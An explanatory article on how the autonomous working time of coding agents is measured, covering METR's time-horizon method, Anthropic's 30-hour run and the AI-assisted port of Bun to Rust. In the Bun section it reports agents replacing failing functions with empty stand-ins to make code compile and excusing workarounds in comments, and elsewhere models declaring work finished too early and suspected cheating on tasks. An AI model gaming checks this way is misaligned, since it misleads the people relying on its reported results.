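# Measuring whether a coding AI can work on its own for long periods: benchmarks, milestones and prediction targets

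## What an "engineering AI" is, and three ways to time its work

An engineering AI is a coding AI that can take a software project from instruction to finished result without human help. This definition is rough, and people disagree about what meets it. Some would count a program that works overnight without prompting, while others would require one that can replace a team of engineers for a year. The loose definition causes problems because people who disagree about the pace of AI often disagree about when this system will arrive, or whether it already has.

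Today's candidates are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so that they can read files, run code and act on the results. For example, an agent asked to repair a broken date field on a website might search the code for the field, edit a file, run the site's tests, read the error message and edit again.

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold (also called a "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* lists problems the company had to solve in building Claude Code: how an agent keeps its memory over a long task, which actions need a user's permission, and how several agents work towards one goal. The choice of scaffold affects the result. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify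 SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt found that current models could produce the largest software projects with a moderately sophisticated scaffold but not with very basic ones.

A verifier is a set of tests, or a program, that automatically checks whether a task was done. For a function that sorts names, it might be a file of a hundred jumbled lists with the correct order of each. Human time is how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, pays professionals to attempt its test tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An engineer who already knew the project would be quicker.

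### Why forecasters want to know

Much of AI research consists of writing and running code. If agents can do that part alone, a company can try more ideas with the same staff and build its next model sooner, and that model can take over more of the work. Forecasts of automated AI research therefore depend heavily on estimates of when coding agents will stop needing people, and small changes in assumptions can shift these forecasts substantially. In a January note on the limits of METR's measurements, a researcher at the organisation (2026) pointed to the parameter in the AI Futures timelines model that controls how fast growth in task length accelerates. Changing it can shift the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

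Greenblatt's own forecast shows the same dependence. He raised his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. One of his main reasons was that he had watched agents complete software tasks that would take people months or years.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback has begun. *AI is now building AI twice as fast* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2026) describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The acceleration seems to start around October 2025, roughly when Claude, Anthropic's model, became able to write code for hours at a time. This timing is only weak evidence that Claude caused the acceleration, and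 Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores fit a speed-up of only 1.4 times. METR has since published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Three quantities under one name

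Companies, journalists and forum posters all report "hours of autonomous work", but they can mean any of three things. The first is elapsed running time, from the start of a run to its end. The second is the human time of the work completed, so a task that takes a person eight hours counts as eight hours, however fast the agent was. The third is the time between human interventions, or how long the agent went before somebody had to correct it, answer a question or restart it.

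METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is a human-time measure. It is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Readers so often mistake it for how long the model runs that METR's FAQ begins by saying it isn't.

Ordinary cases pull the three quantities apart, as some made-up figures show.

| Case | Elapsed running time | Human time of the work | Time between interventions |
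|---|---|---|---|
| An agent waits ten hours for a build, then fixes one line | 10 hours | A few minutes, or 10 hours if the wait counts | 10 hours |
| An agent does a week's work in an hour | 1 hour | 40 hours | 1 hour at most |
| Fifty agents each do a separate one-hour job, side by side, in ten minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour, fifty times over | 10 minutes at most |
| An agent works for thirty days with 15 minutes of advice a day | 30 days | Whatever the project would take a person | About 1 day |

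A build is the step that turns source code into a program a computer can run, and on a large project it can be slow. An agent that waits for one runs for a long time but does almost no work. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a commenter in a LessWrong thread started by the user tdko argued that anyone could get 30 hours of "continuous" work out of an old model by slowing its output down. Waiting also makes human time ambiguous. If a build takes ten hours, a person would start it and go and do something else, so the task takes ten hours by the clock but only minutes of labour, and whoever measures human time has to decide which to count. Long waits also occur in practice. On one AI research task, Greenblatt's agents got less done than they could have because they spent so much time waiting for experiments to finish.

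For the fast agent, by contrast, running time tends to understate successful work, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. The time between interventions also understates it, since it cannot exceed the length of the run. A faster model that did exactly the same job would score worse on both measures.

Under METR's rule for cases like the fifty agents, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could hand the problems out to a thousand people. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide this way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. By this rule, the fifty agents have shown that they can do one-hour tasks, and can do a large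 number of them. An employer might care more about how much work they can do, but that is weak evidence of whether one agent can carry out a long project.

The case with fifteen minutes of human help a day is the hardest of the four to judge. That help adds up to seven and a half hours over thirty days, a negligible share of the labour, but Greenblatt expects advice on that scale to make a substantial difference, because agents lose sight of the bigger picture and make mistakes that are obvious even to a person who barely knows the project. A strict definition would call this assisted work, yet human engineers get at least that much attention from their managers and are still considered able to do their jobs. The researcher at METR raised the same problem when he asked whether a hypothetical AI with a three-year time horizon would replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager or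 one who gets none. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a human, so its data cannot answer this. He also warned against counting interventions as if each took the same time, because an agent that needs half as many will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each rescue will then take longer.

Some measures combine two of the quantities. For example, OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

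### The 30-hour run

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, it wrote that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The claim soon became a standard example of machine autonomy, though the original wording is modest. Anthropic did not describe the tasks or mention a chat application in the announcement.

Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had spent 30 hours building a workplace chat app like Slack or Teams. It produced about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it had completed the task. Anthropic supplied these details, and its researcher Sholto Douglas also described a test of this kind at an event held by The Information. However, Edwards (2025) noted in the Ars Technica article *Anthropic says its new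 AI model "maintained focus" for 30 hours* that the company had given no specifics about the tasks.

Accounts of the human role differ as well. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) describes the model as working "on its own". In Fortune, Nolan's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025) refers to "minimal oversight", which allows for some human help. A year later, Rodriguez retold the story with "no human stepping in". Anthropic's own sentence about the 30 hours does not specify the human role. The announcement also quotes a customer who says the model "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding" but does not explain what "autonomous" covers. Rodriguez's wording is the firmest, but none of these accounts offers evidence of how much people helped.

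So the 30 hours are elapsed running time. Anthropic did not publish the other two quantities, an estimate of how long a person would need to build the same application and a record of when people stepped in. It also did not publish the success rate, so this could be the one good run out of two or out of fifty. It is only somewhat reassuring that the model stopped when the task was complete, because someone has to decide that it is complete, and Greenblatt found that later, stronger Claude models tended to treat the work as finished before they had tried the harder improvements.

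METR tested the same model soon afterwards, and the tdko thread reports a 50% time horizon of 1 hour 53 minutes, about a sixteenth of the advertised figure. One participant said the gap had lowered his trust in Anthropic's publicity. The two numbers are compatible, though. A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks will sometimes succeed on much longer ones, and it may also run for 30 hours on work that would take a person an afternoon or a month. Putting both figures on one scale is a mistake, but people did so immediately. *We are on an exponential curve*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated the 30 hours as a jump in the task duration that METR tracks. A reader replied that the number reflected continued effort and that he would wait for METR's evaluation.

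The run shows only that by late 2025 an agent could work coherently for more than a day. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4, had managed seven hours by the same kind of count. An engineering AI needs this persistence, but it also needs much more.

### The Bun port

A better-documented case came in July 2026, when the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026) described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved Bun, a large toolkit he had written, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs and has over 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves the programmer to release memory by hand, and the team kept finding crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing so. Rust's compiler, the program that translates and checks the code, rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner had an interest in the outcome, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December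 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

The Zig code ran to 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and he tried the whole procedure on three files before using it on the rest. About 50 workflows, each an automated loop of agents, did the port. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked only for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or 64 agents in total. The port took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

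Elapsed running time is easy to state, but the only figure for human time is Sumner's own estimate that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year. That is about 6,000 hours at 167 working hours a month, the conversion METR uses. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, so he is well placed to guess, but nobody timed a comparable team. METR also times people who are new to the code, and they would presumably have taken longer than the engineers in his estimate.

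METR's rule about divisible work further complicates the 6,000-hour figure. Translating 1,448 files one at a time is close to the case of the fifty agents, but the later stages were harder to divide. When the agents had written all the code, none of it worked. It had circular dependencies, and fixing them exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Then 972 test files failed in the first full test run on the project's servers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, so most of the 11 days were spent making the pieces work together. The agents could still split much of that work by file or module, so 6,000 hours describes the total amount of labour and would be a poor estimate of the longest single task Claude can sustain.

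Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and telling Claude to change the loops when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to disrupt one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He gave the reviewing agents a rule against long comments that excused workarounds, and a few hours later the problem had gone. He did not log how long the agents ran between such corrections. If he worked twelve hours a day, he put in about 130 hours of supervision for an estimated 6,000 hours of engineering, a ratio of about 45 to 1. That is a lot of engineering for one person to supervise, but it doesn't show whether the agents could have done the work alone. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about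 AI tools, praised the port as an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and a good part of that sophistication came from Sumner.

The project also had an unusually good verifier in Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, so they work regardless of the language Bun itself is written in, and on one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since repaired. One arose because the two languages treat a certain kind of check differently. Rust removes the check, along with any work inside it, from the version users receive, so the fault did not appear in the version developers use for debugging. Claude Code has run on the new code since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy.

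Greenblatt's experiments give some idea of what happens with less supervision. He set agents on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, wrote one to two hours of guidance, and then mostly reminded them of priorities and prompted them to continue. He estimated that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, with low code quality and various bugs. He used earlier models than Sumner and different projects, so we can't attribute the gap between their results to supervision alone.

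### What a definition has to fix

Whether the Bun port was the work of an engineering AI depends on how the term is defined. An operational definition, one that two people could apply to the same run and get the same answer, has to settle five choices.

Any claim about how long an AI can work must specify the tasks. Greenblatt estimates that, compared with METR's test tasks, models can handle work about 20 times longer on software projects that are easy to check and need no new ideas, but two or three times shorter on tasks drawn at random from inside AI companies. Porting software that has a complete test suite is at the long end of that range, and work that needs judgment is at the short end. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of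 the results useful.

The required reliability changes the answer just as much. Greenblatt predicted that at the end of 2026, AIs would succeed half the time on his easily checked tasks when the projects required years to decades of human work. At 90% reliability, he expected something more like hours or days. A single showcase, such as the 30-hour run or the port, doesn't provide a success rate.

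A definition needs to specify what help is allowed before the run as well as during it. A rule that only forbids interruptions would allow Sumner's three hours of preparation and his porting guide. The definition can allow an opening instruction of any length, cap its length, or allow the daily quarter of an hour.

A budget is necessary because an agent can succeed by making many attempts. Greenblatt allows the AI to spend roughly as much on computing and experiments as a human would cost for the same work. Sumner estimates that the port cost $55,000 per engineer-year, far less than an experienced engineer earns in the United States, so it meets this condition, though his estimate leaves out his own time. Anyone who needs the result by a certain date also needs a limit on elapsed time.

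Someone also has to judge whether the work succeeded. In the port, the tests and then Sumner decided; in the 30-hour run, Anthropic did, as far as outsiders can tell. Suppose an agent qualifies only if, in at least eight of ten attempts, it ports an open-source project of over 100,000 lines, receives no human message after the first, costs no more than the engineers it replaces, and passes tests that an outside group wrote and kept hidden. The Bun port would fail because the agent received further human messages, and a single attempt couldn't establish the success rate anyway. Someone who cares about what one engineer can now get done could reasonably object that this definition measures the wrong thing.

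## How human task length becomes a score for a model

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which settles most of these choices in advance. METR runs each agent on a fixed task suite, gives it no help after the opening instructions, limits how much text it can generate and how long it can take, scores the result with a program, and sets the required success rate at 50% or 80%.

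METR wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. An ordinary benchmark measures the share of its tasks that a model solves, so it stops being informative once strong models solve nearly all of them. A test hard enough for a 2025 model gives every 2019 model a score of about zero. Measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people can place both weak and strong models on the same scale. The method adapts item response theory, which exam designers use to put people and questions on one scale, so that someone whose ability matches a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. Exam designers usually infer difficulty from who answered correctly, but METR bases it on how long people need, so a model's score is in minutes or hours.

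### Timing people on the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from sample files how to convert data between two formats, and write the script (56 minutes) |
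| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Difficult engineering for machine-learning research |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks to score language models from before 2023, which could do very little of the longer work. A task of about ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common open-source package. Jobs that might be worth paying for on their own take at least about an hour. In one eight-hour task, the agent must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

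To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hired baseliners, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and it asks them to work as fast as they can. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baseliner attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which ratios matter, and one very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average.

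The human time for a task is based only on successful attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that took about two hours for the people who completed it, and an agent that completes half of such tasks may be no less reliable than the people METR hired. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

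Some human times are estimated or fixed rather than measured. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated how long a person would need. All RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a scaffold, either its own or a commercial one such as Claude Code, and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model with that scaffold on a separate, larger set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now makes six per task, which comes to roughly 1,000 per model. The process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and people have to review suspected cheating.

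Several runs are necessary because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Each run counts as a success or a failure, even on tasks that produce a graded score, such as how much faster a program became. To succeed on a graded HCAST task, the agent has to reach the same target score that the baseliner was trying to reach.

METR also adjusts for similar tasks. Many tasks belong to families, such as a series of data-conversion problems, and a model that is good at one task in a family will probably be good at the rest. To keep large families from dominating the result, Kwa and colleagues divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

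### Fitting the curve

Each task now has a human time and a success rate. Agents tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across models fell fairly steadily as the logarithm of human time rose. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 to 10 minutes is the same size step as going from 5 to 10 hours, because both double the time.

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to its successes and failures:

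P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and b that best match the model's record. When t equals h, t/h is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so P is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives (t/h)^b = 1/4, so t = h / 4^(1/b). The smaller b is, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between about 0.77 and 1.

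Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a much flatter curve. On the original suite, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The ratio of the two is 10.7, so 4^(1/b) = 10.7 and b = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585.

With h and b known, the formula gives a success rate for a task of any length. A 40-hour task takes 2,400 minutes, which is 8.3 times the model's 50% horizon. Raising 8.3 to the power 0.585 gives about 3.45, so P is 1/4.45. The formula therefore predicts that a model with a horizon of under five hours will complete about 22% of tasks that take a person a full working week. The original suite had no 40-hour tasks on which METR could check this. Its longest task took about 30 hours, and only 14 of its 170 tasks took eight hours or more.

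A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much the steepness matters. tdko reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which gives b a value of about 0.81. These are the success rates that the formula gives for the two models:

| Human time of the task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
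| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has more than twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer, and for tasks under about 20 minutes its curve is slightly lower than GPT-5's. Someone who gives an agent long jobs and can discard the failures would see a large improvement from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while someone who needs short jobs done reliably would hardly notice a difference. However, both 80% figures depend on the shape of the curve, and a small difference between them could easily be noise.

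The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is closer to an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't than to an even chance on every task of that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's FAQ. Retrying would therefore help with only some of the failures.

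Engineers often want much higher reliability than 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The logistic curve is an approximation. Kwa and colleagues called the fit "fairly good" but noted a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the HCAST tasks. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed a curved relationship between human time and difficulty, and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

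### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line means that the horizon grows by the same factor every year. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the line's slope.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of how quickly the horizon doubles. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes in the original paper. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years, or about one doubling every six months. Kwa and colleagues used all the leading models between those dates and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

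The interval comes from bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of task families, tasks and runs from the existing ones, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeats the whole calculation. The spread of the answers over 10,000 draws indicates how much the result depends on which tasks and runs happened to be in the data.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon, because many errors affect all the models alike. If the baseliners were slow, and every task really takes an expert half as long as METR thinks, every horizon should be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error of this kind shifts the date when models reach a given horizon. Even if the horizons were ten times too long, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at the original pace. When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty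 in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version he tried, while the horizons themselves were less stable. However, errors that grow with task length can change the doubling time.

The choice of starting date makes a bigger difference. o3 was already well above the long-run line in the original paper, and Kwa and colleagues suggested that progress might have accelerated in 2024. METR later calculated the doubling time for three periods, first with the original suite and then with Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite it introduced in January 2026.

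| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the original scores for the oldest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Much of the confusion about METR's trend comes from people quoting different cells of this table. The horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, roughly every four months since 2023, and every three months since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The fastest figures are also based on the fewest models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it used only seven.

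### Time Horizon 1.1

METR enlarged the suite because few of its tasks were still difficult for models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. METR also revised the description, the human time or both for another 53. It generally changed or removed tasks because they had confusing instructions, had scoring errors, or were easy for an agent to cheat on.

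The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 in the original suite to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, compared with six of the original 14, and it estimated the length of the rest. As models improve, their scores therefore depend increasingly on METR's estimates of how long people would need.

These are the 50% horizons of some leading models on both versions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

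| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 hours (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 hours (0.5–1.8) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 hours (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
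| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | | At least 16 hours |

The new version lowered the scores of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Any doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included.

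At the same time, METR moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the original tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the overall shift to the new tasks and to chance.

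In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Only the scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in the table date from after that correction, so the last few rows are not strictly comparable.

Longer horizons partly reflect better recovery from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures, but only two of the o1 failures, the agent kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. Cases of giving up too early rose from eight to 16, but o1 was failing on harder tasks, so the counts don't show that it gave up more readily on the same work. The drop in repetition matters because an agent stuck repeating itself can't finish a long project alone, however well it writes code.

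### The ceiling at 16 hours

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is almost too wide to be useful. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Because it failed few of the longest tasks, a curve that crosses 50% success at 12 hours fits the results only slightly better than one that crosses at 30 hours.

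The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee pointed out that this apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The intervals don't show whether it was real.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, described the model as having reached the upper edge of METR's range. Anyone following the trend can't tell from "at least 16 hours" whether a model has just reached the limit or is far beyond it.

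The 80% horizon was still somewhat informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from METR's 80% chart that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is about four hours. The suite has tasks both shorter and longer than that, so the estimate depends less on how the model would perform on tasks longer than any in the suite. Four hours is about nine times Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, but the Opus figure came from the original suite, so changes to the tasks may account for some of the gain.

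Because direct measurement had reached its limit, some people turned to indirect estimates. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Naam notes that among the models METR measured, a rise of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the earlier relationship between index score and horizon still holds above 16 hours, where METR couldn't check it.

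### TH2 and the November 2026 update

METR used a new set of tasks, TH2, in the report of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. It describes the lengths of the long tasks as estimates.

METR would rely on estimates for month-long tasks because timing people on them would take too long. At 167 working hours a month, the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original paper would cover only 15 attempts. If people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, only seven or eight of those would produce a usable time. Each attempt would also take a month to finish, and a lab might release another model in that time.

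With the new tasks included, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The figure is between the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2024 and the 131 days it gave for models since 2023. The previous change of tasks shifted the doubling time by about as much without any change in the models, so the increase from 89 to 110 days should not be read as a slowdown. The update also found weaker results on work that requires judgement, so the exponential trend describes tasks whose results a program can check.

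After Time Horizon 1.1 came out, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that growth would probably slow to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. By November 2026, the doubling time was still about half the original seven months, which counts against that prediction. However, the prediction also covers 2027, and a doubling time fitted over several years would be slow to show a recent change.

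At the new pace of 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) in about spring 2027, rather than spring 2028 at the original 207 days. Both dates start from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in spring 2026, which is 3.4 doublings short of one month, and would be earlier if its true horizon was well above 16 hours. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their long-run trend to a one-month horizon in mid-2029, though they noted that extrapolating the faster trend since 2024 gave 2027 or even late 2026.

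Even then, a model with a one-month horizon would succeed on only half of month-long tasks. If its 80% horizon were a quarter as long, as it seems to be for Claude Mythos Preview, that would be about 42 hours. If its success curve were as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, the 80% horizon would be about 16 hours, or two working days.

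## How far the time horizon can be trusted

METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview sounds as if the model can do a professional's two-day job. That follows only if all of these are true:

- The model succeeds about half the time on 16-hour tasks in METR's suite.
- Those tasks really take the people METR hires about 16 hours.
- A professional who already has the job would need about as long.
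- The job is similar to the test tasks.
- Succeeding half the time is good enough.

### Too few long tasks

METR has few tasks near the length at which a strong model's success rate falls to half. The 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 range from about one second to 30 hours. In a March 2026 audit of its own method, METR concluded that task selection causes more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis, often a factor of two in each direction. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wider, at 5 to 66 hours. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote in METR's January note on limitations that he had no idea whether even the older Claude Opus 4.5 had a true horizon of 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

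The suite is small because good tasks are expensive. In reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), Kwa said that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. The tasks were enough to measure growth over six years, but only 14 were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for leading models in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the subjects of those 14 tasks are public, so an AI company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

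A few tasks can change a score considerably. Only five of the 228 tasks come from RE-Bench, and all five are public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. When METR left out every public task, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 may just be very good at the optimisation problems in RE-Bench, which is a real ability, but five tasks are weak evidence about 12-hour work in general.

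The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also made strong models look better. METR's software fitted a curve to each model's results but penalised steepness, so every curve came out slightly too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a curve that falls too gently across them reaches 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake also tended to make weak models' horizons too short, so progress looked a little faster than it was.

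Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon. The logistic curve treats success on very short tasks as almost certain, so a few failures there flatten it, which can move the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35%. The one that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it gives every model the same steepness.

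These alternatives generally keep Claude Opus 4.6's estimate inside its original interval, so they don't prove the 12-hour figure wrong. But most of them lower the estimate, and eight hours is at least as believable as 12. Claude Mythos Preview is even closer to the upper end of the task suite, so its figure depends even more on such choices.

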